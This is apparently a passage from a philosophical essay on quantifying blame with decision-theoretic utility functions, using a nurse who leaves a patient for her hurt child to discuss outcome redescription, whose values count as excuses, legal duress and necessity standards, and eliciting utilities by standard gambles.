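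Adding this detail to outcomes creates a problem in Savage's theory. He assumes preferences over *every* way of assigning consequences to states, including an act that results in the nurse comforting a hurt child even when her child is not hurt. No such act exists, and it is hard to see how she could compare it with others. The finer the descriptions, the more of these impossible acts there are. The problem is less serious for a judge of blame who assigns the utilities directly instead of inferring them from someone's choices. But the judge still needs to know when to stop adding detail, and Savage's requirement doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what is relevant. Mamou makes the general point that standard decision theory presupposes that the description captures what matters to the person choosing, so it can't be used to assess whether the description is legitimate.

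### The last apple

An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why it matters how we describe an outcome. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. So she prefers nothing to the apple when those are her only options, but prefers the same apple to nothing when there is a second apple.

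This violates the usual conditions for consistent choice. One of them, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks one option over another shouldn't pick the rejected option when both are available again. But the guest's behaviour isn't strange. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused. To tell whether someone's choices are consistent, we have to refer to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

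This case is easy to redescribe. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the guest as wanting to avoid appearing greedy as well as to eat apples, and her choices fit that objective perfectly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are then different outcomes, and a fixed utility function can give them different values.

Options can also affect choices by changing beliefs. In an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957), a restaurant customer orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak if frog's legs are also on the menu. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he may reason that a cook who serves them probably knows how to cook a steak. A fixed utility function over good steak, bad steak and chicken can explain this choice without redescribing the outcomes, because only the probability of a good steak has changed. Similarly, a judge's beliefs may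 change on learning that a second nurse was sitting near the patient.

In a possibly apocryphal story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. The waitress comes back to say that there is also cherry. "In that case," he says, "I'll have blueberry." It is a joke because he has no reason to switch. But his case is formally the same as the polite guest's, so redescription makes his choices consistent too, if we let "apple pie with no cherry pie available" be an outcome of its own.

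When judging blame, outcomes that mention the other options need extra care, because the formula already compares the act with each of them. Suppose the nurse could have phoned a colleague, which makes her blame 0.285 when her child is hurt. A judge who thinks it disgraceful to go home without phoning might also lower the value of being at home from 0.6 to 0.2. The comparison with staying would then give 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the judge would have counted her failure to phone against her twice.

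### Broome's restriction

John Broome has tried to say which redescriptions are legitimate. In his example, which Mamou retells, a man called Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences are circular, which most theories of rationality rule out.

Maurice replies that staying at home is two different outcomes, because it would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering but not if he could have gone to Rome. His ranking is then no longer circular. From best to worst, it is: home-instead-of-Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home-instead-of-mountaineering.

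But anybody can do this with any preferences. If we label each option with the alternative it was up against, Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes instead of three, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Preferences can form a circle only if the choices share outcomes, so there could never be a circle. The requirement that preferences be transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C) would no longer rule out anything a person might choose.

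Broome considers two ways of preventing this. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but to require indifference between them where it isn't rational to care about the difference. The two proposals are equivalent for a utility function, because two entries in the table with the same number have the same effect as one entry. Both let the polite guest assign different utilities to her apples, since it is reasonable to care about leaving something for others, but Morgenbesser may not do the same with his pies unless he has a reason to care about the difference.

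On this view, the nurse's two evenings at home can have different values, because it is rational to care whether a hurt child has her mother with her. Two evenings at home that differ only in that one is a Tuesday and the other a Wednesday must have the same value.

But this looks circular, because we wanted a rule to constrain which values a person may have, and to apply it we must already know which differences are worth caring about. Broome would accept that, and he uses the point against followers of David Hume. Hume thought that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched was not being unreasonable. A moderate Humean adds that preferences must at least be consistent. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean." Consistency constrains what people actually choose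 only if there are also rules about what it is rational to care about, and a Humean who accepts such rules has given up the view that reason never condemns a preference on its own.

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about, rather than what he *should* care about. If Maurice would choose home-instead-of-Rome over mountaineering, were such a choice possible, then the distinction matters to him and he may use it. If he just hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, he is irrational.

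Mamou thinks Dreier's question can give the wrong answer. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. The circle in her preferences comes from her feelings about Rome, so she may have no desire to choose home-instead-of-Rome over the mountains. She fails Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. One could also ask her about all the other imaginary choices, but that would demand a lot of her.

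Dreier's question is also too permissive for judging blame. A ward manager may sincerely care whether the nurse who left was his friend. If sincerity were enough, he could give the outcome "at home, and my friend" a higher value and excuse her.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who hoped to derive values from consistency alone. A judge of blame isn't trying to do that and has to rely on some values anyway. Broome's rule requires the judge to state them. The reasoning would be viciously circular only if the judge gave "at home" a higher value because the nurse deserves less blame, which is the conclusion the calculation is meant to reach. But someone can accept or reject the reason "a frightened child needs her mother" before deciding how much to blame the nurse.

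### Restating moral theories

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available act has a better outcome. Critics object with the case of a doctor who kills a healthy patient to use her organs for others. A consequentialist can reply that the killing is itself a very bad part of the outcome. In 1993 Dreier gave a general method for such replies, which is to count every feature of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If a theory requires people to keep promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, and as one worse than any amount of anything else if the theory forbids *ever* breaking a promise.

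Philosophers call this "consequentializing" a theory. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) names Dreier and Douglas Portmore among those who have claimed, or nearly claimed, that every moral theory can be consequentialized. If they are right, consequentialism seems to have no content, because "do whatever has the best outcome" would mean little more than "do whatever is right".

Brown argues that it doesn't always work. He asks for exactly one ranking of possible worlds, the same for everybody and in every situation, such that the right acts are always the ones leading to the highest-ranked world available. He then proves that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

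- Any two people with the same options have the same right acts.
- There is always at least one right act.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

A theory that forbids you to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two breaks the first condition, because it gives each person the special task of not killing anyone *herself*. A theory with absolute prohibitions breaks the second if a person can't avoid violating one of them. A theory breaks the third if it says an act is right as long as it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best option. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120, only the act producing 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the act producing 80 becomes right, even though the option producing 100 is still available.

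This is the same problem as in the last apple example, and we could again respond by letting the value of a world depend on the alternatives to it. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the theory equally well. Once each world is labelled with the situation it belongs to, nobody ever has to choose between worlds with different labels. We could change how worlds with different labels rank against each other without changing which acts are right, so the theory would no longer pick out a single thing called "the good".

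Context-dependent utilities are partly arbitrary in the same way. A judge could add 10 to every utility on the evening when the child is hurt, and nothing on the ordinary evening, without changing either score. So we can't use U(O;X) to tell whether the nurse is better off at home on one evening than on the other, unless the judge adds some reason for comparing them. This doesn't matter for calculating blame, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the utilities as a record of how well people's evenings went.

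Some philosophers do not accept Brown's limits. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that a consequentialism that is neutral between people can include constraints such as the one against killing, if we assess outcomes from a first-person perspective. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, can also hold neutral versions of their view. He also argues that deontologists and consequentialists need not disagree about which acts are right.

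The nurse's blame depends on whose perspective the judge uses. Suppose that if she stays, two colleagues can go home to their own hurt children. A judge who counts all outcomes, as Hammond and Belle do, and values the patient being unharmed at 0.4 and each comforted child at 0.5 will find staying much better than leaving. Staying then has no extra cost, and the nurse's blame is 0.40. If the utility function includes her own child's comfort but not that of her colleagues' children, leaving has an expected utility of 0.80 and staying has 0.36. The extra cost of staying is then 0.44, and her blame is 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224. Both calculations use the label "child comforted", so the judge has to specify which children it covers.

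A successful restatement preserves the original theory's verdicts. To make the consequentializer's task easier, Brown defines consequentialism so that it makes no claim about *why* acts are right. He considers the objection that the result is not a restatement at all. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds an exact replica next door and paints that blue, your house is still red. Brown responds by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize, much as chemists once defined phlogiston as whatever burning things release. This is allowed, but "good" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

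Redescribing the nurse's evening involves a similar loss. Someone may think that a parent has a *right* to go to her injured child, and that weighing the child's comfort against the patient's safety is a mistake. A value of 0.5 for "child comforted" gives this person the score she wants, 0.16, but it also implies that enough of some other good could outweigh the child's comfort, which she would deny. The two views may therefore disagree about other evenings, even though they agree about this one.

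### A test for redescriptions

The next evening is a useful test of a redescription because the redescription can fail there. One possibility is that a judge gives "at home" a separate value for each evening. If the nurse can only leave or stay, δ is 0.4 and N is 1, her blame is 0.4 × (1 − the value of being at home). A judge who wants a score of 0.3 can choose a value of 0.25, and one who wants 0.1 can choose 0.75. Any score above zero and up to 0.4 is available, so a judge could find utilities to match even randomly chosen verdicts. Such a function fits every past case but implies nothing about a new one, so no verdict could count against it.

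The next two rules do have implications. The first values being at home at 0.6 whenever the child is hurt and 0.1 otherwise. The second is the earlier redescription, which assigns 0.1 to being at home and 0.5 to the child being comforted. Both give the same results for the original two evenings. Here are three new evenings, again with δ at 0.4 and N at 1.

| New evening | Blame if home is worth 0.6 when the child is hurt | Blame if comforting the child is worth 0.5 |
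|---|---|---|
| The child is in hospital and the nurse goes to her there | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The child is in hospital but the nurse goes home | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| The child is at home and her grandmother is already comforting her | 0.16 | 0.36 |

When the nurse's child is injured, the rule about being at home wrongly assigns her more blame for rushing to the child's bedside than for going home and leaving the child alone in the hospital. The rule about comfort correctly assigns more blame for leaving the child alone, because it captures what mattered about the injury.

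The grandmother is a harder case. If she can comfort the child as well as the nurse can, 0.36 seems right, since the nurse gains only an evening at home by leaving. Some people will think a hurt child needs her mother, and that 0.36 is much too harsh. They can replace "child comforted" with "child comforted by a parent", which brings the score back to 0.16. But this corrects a claim about what matters and applies to every nurse on the ward, so they also have to accept what the new rule implies about a father who is already at home.

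A feature belongs in the outcome if the judge can say why it matters without mentioning the verdict, and can then apply it to cases that weren't used to choose its value. Some philosophers hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. A judge who agrees can include combinations of features, as long as there is a reason for each combination. But ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 possible contexts, so a judge who gives each context its own value has 1,024 numbers to choose and defend, compared with ten for a judge who gives each circumstance a single weight.

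Passing this test doesn't make a value a good excuse. A judge could include "watching the cup final" in the outcome, explain that the nurse loves football, and apply the same value to every nurse who loves it and every final. This rule is clear and has definite implications, so if anything is wrong with it, it must be that the nurse's own enthusiasm shouldn't determine how bad her leaving is.

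## Deciding whose values may excuse an act

Suppose a nurse values any evening at home at 0.6 simply because she loves being there. If the judge measures cost by the nurse's own utility function, the cost of staying at work is 0.6, and her blame for leaving an unsteady patient is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The nurse whose child is hurt gets the same score. A colleague who values her evenings at 0.9 would get only 0.04. So the more someone wants her own way, the less we blame her for taking it, which can't be right.

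This mistake is easy to make with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because it pairs the agent's probabilities with a utility function for the agent's preferences. Friedenberg and Halpern allow the costs to be society's instead, but they don't say which to prefer. A judge can't avoid the choice by adjusting the cost weight, either. Raising N from 1 to 6 brings the home-loving nurse's blame back to 0.36, but only by in effect valuing her evening at 0.1.

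The problem gets worse if cost covers all outcomes, as it does for Hammond and Belle, because a nurse who hopes the patient falls is then less to blame for his fall than one who cares about him. On an ordinary evening, if a nurse values the patient being unharmed at 0.4 and being at home at 0.1, her blame for leaving is 0.40. If she doesn't care about the patient at all, staying costs her an extra 0.1 and her blame drops to 0.36. If she hates him and values his being unharmed at −0.4, leaving has an expected utility of −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.10, and staying has −0.4 × 0.9 = −0.36. Staying then costs her an extra 0.26, and her blame is 0.4 × 0.74, or about 0.30.

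Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who would benefit from this sort of leniency. They use his case to analyse intention, so applying it to blame is an extension of their work. The man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his nice new shoes. He values each life saved at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5, and the bother of saving anyone at −1. Saving Tom and Jim therefore has a utility of 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, while saving George has 10 − 1 = 9. He saves George. (With these values he would let George die too, if that rescue also ruined his shoes.)

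Suppose Tom dies but would have lived if the man had chosen the other rescue, so δ is 1. The man values his shoes at 10.5. If they are the only burden and N is 12, his blame is (12 − 10.5)/12 = 0.125. If a judge values the shoes at 0.1 instead, the man's blame is 0.99. A score of 0.125 suggests that he had a very good excuse, but his only excuse was an unusual attachment to his shoes.

### What the agent's own values can show

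There is still good reason to consider the agent's own values, because the same demand can be much harder on one person than on another. An observant Jewish nurse who stays late on a Friday may have to work into the Sabbath, a burden most of her colleagues don't share. Waiting alone in a dark car park for an ambulance is much harder for a nurse who was once attacked there. A judge who assigned everyone the same average values would blame some people for refusing things that were a lot to ask of them.

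We also need the agent's own values to explain why she acted. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently if her act didn't affect it. To judge that, we have to know what she wanted. The figure of −10.5 helps show that the man with the shoes meant to keep them clean, but not that he was entitled to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a single utility function for both intention and cost. A modeller who doesn't want selfishness to count as an excuse probably needs a separate function for each.

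Measuring cost by the agent's own values is also unfair to people who ask for little. An ill nurse who thinks her own comfort hardly matters might value going home to bed at 0.05. She would then get a blame score of 0.38 for leaving, more than the 0.36 that a healthy colleague gets for going home to watch television.

### Correcting beliefs and correcting values

For the lazy doctor, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the probabilities he had with the ones he would have had if he had read the warnings. One could do the same with utilities and judge the man with the shoes by the values he should have had.

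The analogy is imperfect because the doctor was wrong about a fact, and reading the leaflet he ignored would have corrected his mistake. There is no similar source for the proper value of an evening at home. Reasonable people who know everything about the ward might value it at 0.05 or 0.2, so a judge who "corrects" the nurse's value to exactly 0.1 may only be imposing his own tastes.

In another respect, though, the case for correcting values is stronger than the case for correcting probabilities. If the doctor had read everything and the literature was wrong, his mistake would excuse him. We would keep his inaccurate probabilities, since we replace them only when he was careless in forming them. But the man with the shoes might have thought carefully for years about what matters in life and sincerely concluded that his shoes matter more than a stranger does. That wouldn't excuse him at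 all, and if anything it is part of what we hold against him.

Criminal law draws a similar distinction between beliefs and values. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that influenced new criminal codes in 34 US states, distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. So a court looks past the person's actual beliefs only for negligence. But both require the risk to be unjustifiable, and in both the court compares the person's conduct with what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done in that situation. If the nurse read the warning on the patient's chart and left anyway, a court would start from the danger she knew about, but it wouldn't use her own values to decide whether an evening at home justified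 the risk.

A judge of blame can follow this approach without pretending that everything has one correct value. The judge can accept the agent's own value if it falls within the range that reasonable people might have, and otherwise use the nearest value in the range. If the range for an ordinary evening at home is 0 to 0.2, a nurse's blame for leaving can be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.40, depending on how much she values the evening. For the nurse who values it at 0.6, the judge uses 0.2, so her blame is 0.32. The range has to be wider for some people, since a person's religion or past can make an unusual value reasonable.

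### The person of reasonable firmness

Courts have a lot of experience deciding what is too much to ask of someone, because defendants sometimes claim that they broke the law under duress. Section 2.09 of the American Law Institute's code allows this defence when somebody used or threatened unlawful force against the defendant or another person, and a "person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist. An accident isn't unlawful force, so a nurse who leaves her ward because her child has fallen off a swing can't plead duress. She might be able to if a kidnapper rang the ward and threatened to hurt the child unless she left. Lyons quotes a similar example from Aristotle, in which a tyrant has a man's parents and children in his power and orders him to do something base to save them.

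The argument for this standard is that we shouldn't blame people for failing where we would have failed ourselves. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* justifies that state's version of the defence on the ground that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The commentary on the Model Penal Code, quoted in the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022), goes further and calls it hypocritical to hold a defendant to a standard that judges won't affirm they "should and could" meet. A ward manager who would have run to her own injured child is in a poor position to severely blame the nurse who did. But the manager can blame the nurse who left just because she loves her evenings at home, since the manager wouldn't have abandoned a patient for that.

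The standard depends on which of the defendant's traits the reasonable person shares. If she shares all of them, including the nurse's passion for being at home, the standard becomes the nurse's own values again. In England and Wales, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, usually only the defendant's age and sex are relevant, though pregnancy, serious physical disability or a recognised mental illness may be. Low IQ isn't relevant, and being easily pressured generally isn't either. These limits keep the standard separate from the defendant's own values, but they are hard on a timid person who couldn't have resisted.

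The standard can also be too lenient if judges take it to mean what people usually do. Suppose most of the nurses on the ward would slip away early on the night of a cup final. A judge who asks only what most nurses would have done will excuse a nurse who leaves to watch the match. Australia's Attorney-General's Department describes a test that replaces the older one of ordinary firmness and requires the defendant's response to the threat to be reasonable. Under that test, people sometimes have to endure the threatened harm even if many others would have given in. A judge of blame needs a similar test, because bad conduct isn't excusable just because it is common.

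The American Law Institute also withholds the duress defence from anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable. The nurse could be in a similar position if she had taken the shift knowing that her small child would be alone with a pan of hot oil. A judge with a context-dependent utility function might then lower the value of her being at home, so that the nurse couldn't use the injury as an excuse. But the child needs comforting just as much whoever is at fault, so the number would no longer measure how good it is for the nurse to be there. It would be better to keep the 0.6 when judging her for leaving the ward, and to judge her separately for leaving the child alone.

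### The lesser evil

An impartial ranking gives the same weight to a good or a harm no matter whom it affects. This is appealing when judging blame because a patient, for example, has not agreed to let his safety depend on his nurse's personal preferences.

Roughly, under section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's code, on the "choice of evils", an act that would otherwise be a crime is justifiable if the person believes it necessary to avoid a harm to himself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. The person's own belief settles whether the act was necessary, unless he was reckless or negligent in forming it and the crime requires only recklessness or negligence. But his opinion about which harm is greater doesn't count; the judge or jury decides that, as *Understanding Criminal Law* explains. Delaware's statute, which Pocket Law's *Justification*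 reproduces, requires the comparison to follow "ordinary standards of intelligence and morality".

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* assumes that every life has equal value. It discusses a ship's crew who threw some passengers out of an overloaded boat, which would otherwise have sunk and killed many more people. It concludes that the defence can justify this if the crew meet all its conditions. A defendant has no defence merely because they think a law is immoral or unwise.

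Courts may not generally operate this way. In *Codifying Necessity*, Hoffheimer finds that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact a general defence of necessity, and that the states with such a defence restrict it significantly. He calls the Model Penal Code's version bad law almost everywhere. The Code's version is useful here because it is carefully drafted and separates what the agent believed from how much it mattered.

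An impartial ranking can leave out the burden an act places on the person who does it. Impartially, Bob's life and Tom's have the same value, and one of the two men will die whatever Bob does. If cost covers all outcomes, then doing nothing and sacrificing himself have the same expected utility, so the sacrifice has no extra cost. The mitigation factor is 1, and Bob is fully to blame for Tom's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own notion of cost avoids this verdict even with an impartial ranking, because it counts Bob's death as a burden on Bob and doesn't offset it with Tom's survival.

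The American Law Institute intended courts to consider duress and choice of evils independently, so that a defendant who fails to establish one may still succeed with the other. The designer of a blame model could likewise assess justification and excuse separately. An impartial ranking of all the outcomes would help to show whether the nurse was justified in leaving, and a reasonable person's estimate of the burden would show how far she could be excused.

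### Whether value itself changes with the circumstances

Besides deciding who sets the values, a judge has to decide whether those values stay the same from one case to the next. Some philosophers deny that they do.

Jonathan Dancy is known for *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to give it back to him, but perhaps it isn't if he stole the book from a library. Someone's enjoyment usually makes an outcome better, but a torturer's enjoyment seems to make it worse. If Dancy is right, we should expect the value of the nurse being at home to vary from case to case, and there may be no formula for how it varies.

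In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a related puzzle from Derek Parfit. Take a population of people with good lives, and add a second group whose lives are less good but still worth living, without making anyone in the first group worse off. Parfit says that the resulting inequality is a bad feature but that, when it arises in this way, it doesn't make the outcome worse. So it seems we can't always tell what a feature contributes without knowing how it came about.

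Shelly Kagan criticised a different assumption, that the features of a case contribute separately and add up. *The Significance of Value Additivity* connects this assumption with what Kagan calls "contrast arguments". The best-known comes from James Rachels, who imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead to gain an inheritance. One drowns his cousin in the bath, and the other finds his cousin drowning and lets him die. They seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that a difference can have no effect in one pair of cases and a large effect in another.

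This can happen because the blame formula multiplies δ by the mitigation factor, so the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a sedated patient can't get out of bed, so leaving him doesn't make a fall more likely. Then δ is 0, and the nurse's blame is 0 whether or not her child is hurt. Someone who compared only those two cases might conclude that the child's injury doesn't affect blame. But with an unsteady patient, the injury cuts her blame from 0.36 to 0.16.

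Adding values can also give the wrong result within the utility function. If either parent's comfort is worth 0.5 to a hurt child, having both parents there isn't necessarily worth 1. The utility function can still be fixed, because it assigns a number to the whole outcome and needn't reach it by adding. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individuals. We can't work out how good that team is by adding up how good its players are, but its quality needn't change from one match to the next.

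Holism is a more serious challenge to fixed values. The usual reply is that the *basic* values are stable while the facts change. The nurse's stable value is comforting her child. In the case of the stolen book, the stable value is that people should return things to their rightful owners, and the friend isn't the owner. As for Parfit's inequality, perhaps it is bad for some people to be worse off than they could have been, but that isn't true of the added group if they would otherwise never have existed.

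A holist can look for exceptions to these values too. For example, comforting a child may be a mistake if she is crying because her father has just told her off for hitting her brother. The defender of stable values can reply that the value lies in comforting a child who is in *pain*, and the holist can then look for an exception to that. I don't think anybody has shown that this process must end, or that it can't.

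Stable basic values are the better starting point for a judge of blame because they have implications for new cases. If a value needs a new exception for every new case, the holist is probably right about that value, and the judge should let it depend on the context. But a single exception is weak evidence for holism, since the first description of what mattered may simply have been careless.

### A parent's special concern

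Requiring the nurse's values to be stable doesn't settle whether she may care more about her own child than about anyone else's. In the earlier example, two colleagues can go home to their own hurt children only if she stays. An impartial ranking assigns 0.6 to each colleague's evening at home, the same as to hers. If she leaves, she gains 0.6, but her colleagues lose a total of 1.2 and the patient's expected loss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Leaving is therefore worse than staying by 0.76 on this ranking.

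Samuel Scheffler proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which sometimes permits people to do less than the best. Kagan, in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, discusses Scheffler's argument that morality must acknowledge the natural independence of the personal point of view. People care about their own lives and projects far more than an impartial ranking would justify, and a morality that ignored this would suit them poorly. Scheffler's prerogative lets a person give her own interests some multiple, M, of their impartial weight. She may do what she prefers as long as M times the sacrifice she avoids is at least as great as the loss to everyone else.

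Suppose M is 2, and the nurse's concern for her child counts among her own interests. If one colleague has a hurt child, the others lose 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76 when the nurse leaves. Her own sacrifice in staying counts for 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so she may go. If two colleagues have hurt children, the loss is 1.36, which is more than 1.2, so she must stay. The prerogative therefore allows limited partiality. It also permits Bob to keep his own life rather than save Tom's.

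But the prerogative alone doesn't solve the problem of selfishness. The man with the shoes values them at 10.5 and the extra life lost through his choice at 10. If we measure his sacrifice by his own values, he may keep his shoes even when M is 1. If the shoes are really worth 0.1, M would have to be 100 for him to be allowed to keep them. So we still need a standard for measuring the sacrifice before we multiply it by M.

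More awkwardly, with M at 2, an ordinary evening at home counts for 0.2, which is more than the patient's expected loss of 0.16, so the nurse would be free to abandon him for it. One could respond that the prerogative suits people like Bob, who owed Tom nothing in particular, and that a nurse on duty has given up some of her freedom by accepting responsibility for the patient. This seems right, but it adds a duty that the multiplier doesn't include.

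Kagan thinks Scheffler's argument fails. In *The limits of morality* (1989), he argues that any successful defence of such permissions must appeal to what the agent loses by acting morally, and he rejects the versions of that appeal he considers. An impartialist can grant that staying is a real loss to the nurse but deny that it matters more because it is hers, since her colleagues' children hurt just as much.

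Impartialists can still value a child's being with her parent more highly than her being with a stranger, because children generally do better when particular people are responsible for them, and a mother usually knows how to calm her own child. But these reasons apply equally to every parent on the ward, so the claims of two colleagues with hurt children still outweigh the claim of one nurse.

An impartialist can also say that the nurse acts wrongly by leaving but deserves little blame, because few parents could have stayed. The cost term in the blame score would then be the burden on a reasonable parent, while whether she was right to go would be judged by an impartial ranking. On the evening with two colleagues, leaving is worse than staying by 0.76, but her blame for the patient's fall is only 0.16.

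## Eliciting a utility function by asking people

A judge who wants to measure the burden on a reasonable parent has to find out how much reasonable parents value an evening at home. Few people can say whether that value is 0.1 or 0.3, but most can say which of two options they prefer. Decision theorists therefore ask people to choose between options, and they work out the numbers from those choices.

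### The standard gamble

The best-known method is the standard gamble. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues used it in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* with 30 testicular cancer patients who were free of disease. The person chooses between living in a given state of health for sure and a gamble that gives perfect health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two equally good. If perfect health has a utility of 1 and death has 0, the gamble has an expected utility of p, so the state of health must also have a utility of p. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be rid of a painful hip gives life with the hip a utility of 0.9.

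The same method works for the nurse. Her best outcome is to be at home with the patient unharmed, and her worst is to be at work when he falls. An interviewer asks a parent to imagine an ordinary evening and compare two options. In the first, the nurse is certainly at home and the patient certainly falls. The second is a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose the parent is indifferent when p is 0.2, and answers 0.8 when the first option is changed to being at work with the patient unharmed. In the earlier calculations, the best outcome on an ordinary evening was worth 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 rather than 1, so we halve both answers to get 0.1 for being at home and 0.4 for the patient's safety.

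The answers depend partly on the method. Stiggelbout and colleagues also used the time trade-off, which asks, for example, how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in a given health state. If the answer is eight, the state's utility is 0.8. The time trade-off and the gamble have often given different utilities for the same state. One likely reason is that people who dislike gambling turn down the gamble unless p is very high, so their answers overstate how good they think the certain state is.

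Some people's answers don't fit any utility function. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Most people say they would rather live with one than die. But *Colostomy Is Better Than Death* (Witteman, Ubel and colleagues, 2010) describes people who prefer a treatment with a 4% chance of death to an otherwise identical one with a 4% chance of colostomy. If death is worse than a colostomy, the treatment with a 4% chance of death must have the lower expected utility. An interviewer therefore needs to ask more than the minimum number of questions, and to go back to the person when the answers conflict.

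### A weight for each feature

The utility function for an ordinary evening is additive, which means that each feature of the outcome has its own weight and the utility is their sum:

U = 0.4 × (patient unharmed) + 0.1 × (at home)

To check whether this form suits a respondent, the interviewer can offer a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, heads means that the nurse is at home and the patient is unharmed, and tails means that she is at work and he falls. In the second, heads means that she is at home and he falls, and tails means that she is at work and he is unharmed. Both tosses give an even chance that the nurse is at home and an even chance that the patient is unharmed. With additive utilities, each toss is therefore worth 0.25, and the respondent should be indifferent between them.

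But the respondent may prefer the first toss because nobody could enjoy an evening at home after hearing that the patient had fallen. If being at home is worth nothing in that case, we replace the second term with 0.1 × (at home) × (patient unharmed). The first toss is still worth 0.25, but the second only 0.2. This function is still fixed, though no longer additive.

Additive weights save a lot of work when there are many features. The EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire, covers five features with five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible states, more than anyone could value. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes the usual solution, in which each person in a large survey values a few states, and researchers use regression to estimate the weights and calculate a utility for every other state.

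### Asking the same question on both evenings

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard textbook on decisions with several objectives, call one set of features *utility-independent* of another if a person's preferences between gambles on the first set stay the same whatever values the second set takes. An interviewer can therefore test for a fixed utility function by asking about the same gambles twice, once supposing that the child is fine and once supposing that she is hurt, and checking whether the answers change.

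Suppose being at home is worth 0.6 when the child is hurt, and the patient's safety is still worth 0.4. The best outcome that evening is worth 1, and the parent gives the following answers.

| Certain outcome | Value of p, ordinary evening | Value of p, child hurt |
|---|---|---|
| At home, patient falls | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 |
| At work, patient unharmed | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4/1 = 0.4 |

The answers differ between the two evenings, so no fixed function of these two features can fit both sets. The judge has to use a context-dependent function or add a feature such as "child comforted" to the outcome.

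But both answers changed, even though the patient's safety was worth 0.4 on both evenings, because each gamble measures an outcome against the best and worst outcomes of the same evening. The table shows only that being at home was worth a quarter as much as the patient's safety on the first evening and one and a half times as much on the second. Being at home might still be worth 0.1, with the patient's safety down to 0.067. The parent would give the same answers, but if cost means the burden on the nurse, her blame for leaving would be 0.36 instead of 0.16.

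The test can also miss a change. If the injury doubled both values, to 0.2 and 0.8, the parent would answer 0.2 and 0.8 on both evenings. Utility independence allows this, because it requires only that

U(O;X) = g(X) + h(X) × U(O), where h(X) is positive.

The added amount g(X) does not affect blame, but h(X) multiplies the cost. In this example h(X) is 2, and the nurse's blame falls from 0.36 to 0.32 although the answers stay the same.

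We therefore need a question that covers both evenings. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the child gets hurt. One arrangement lets the nurse go home for certain if the child is fine and keeps her at work if the child is hurt. The other keeps her at work if the child is fine and gives her a chance q of going home if the child is hurt. If the parent is indifferent when q is 1/6, being at home is worth six times as much on the second evening. When the interviewer asks the same kind of question about the patient's safety, the parent is indifferent only when q is 1, so the patient's safety is worth the same on both evenings. If being at home is worth 0.1 and the patient's safety 0.4 on the first evening, they are worth 0.6 and 0.4 on the second.

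The interviewer should then tell the parent that these numbers imply accepting a *certain* fall to get the nurse home. When the child is hurt, being at home while the patient falls is worth 0.6, and being at work while the patient is safe is worth only 0.4. Many people would be shocked by that and want to revise their answers. If they put the value of being at home below 0.4, the nurse's blame is more than 0.24.

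### Bets and hidden probabilities

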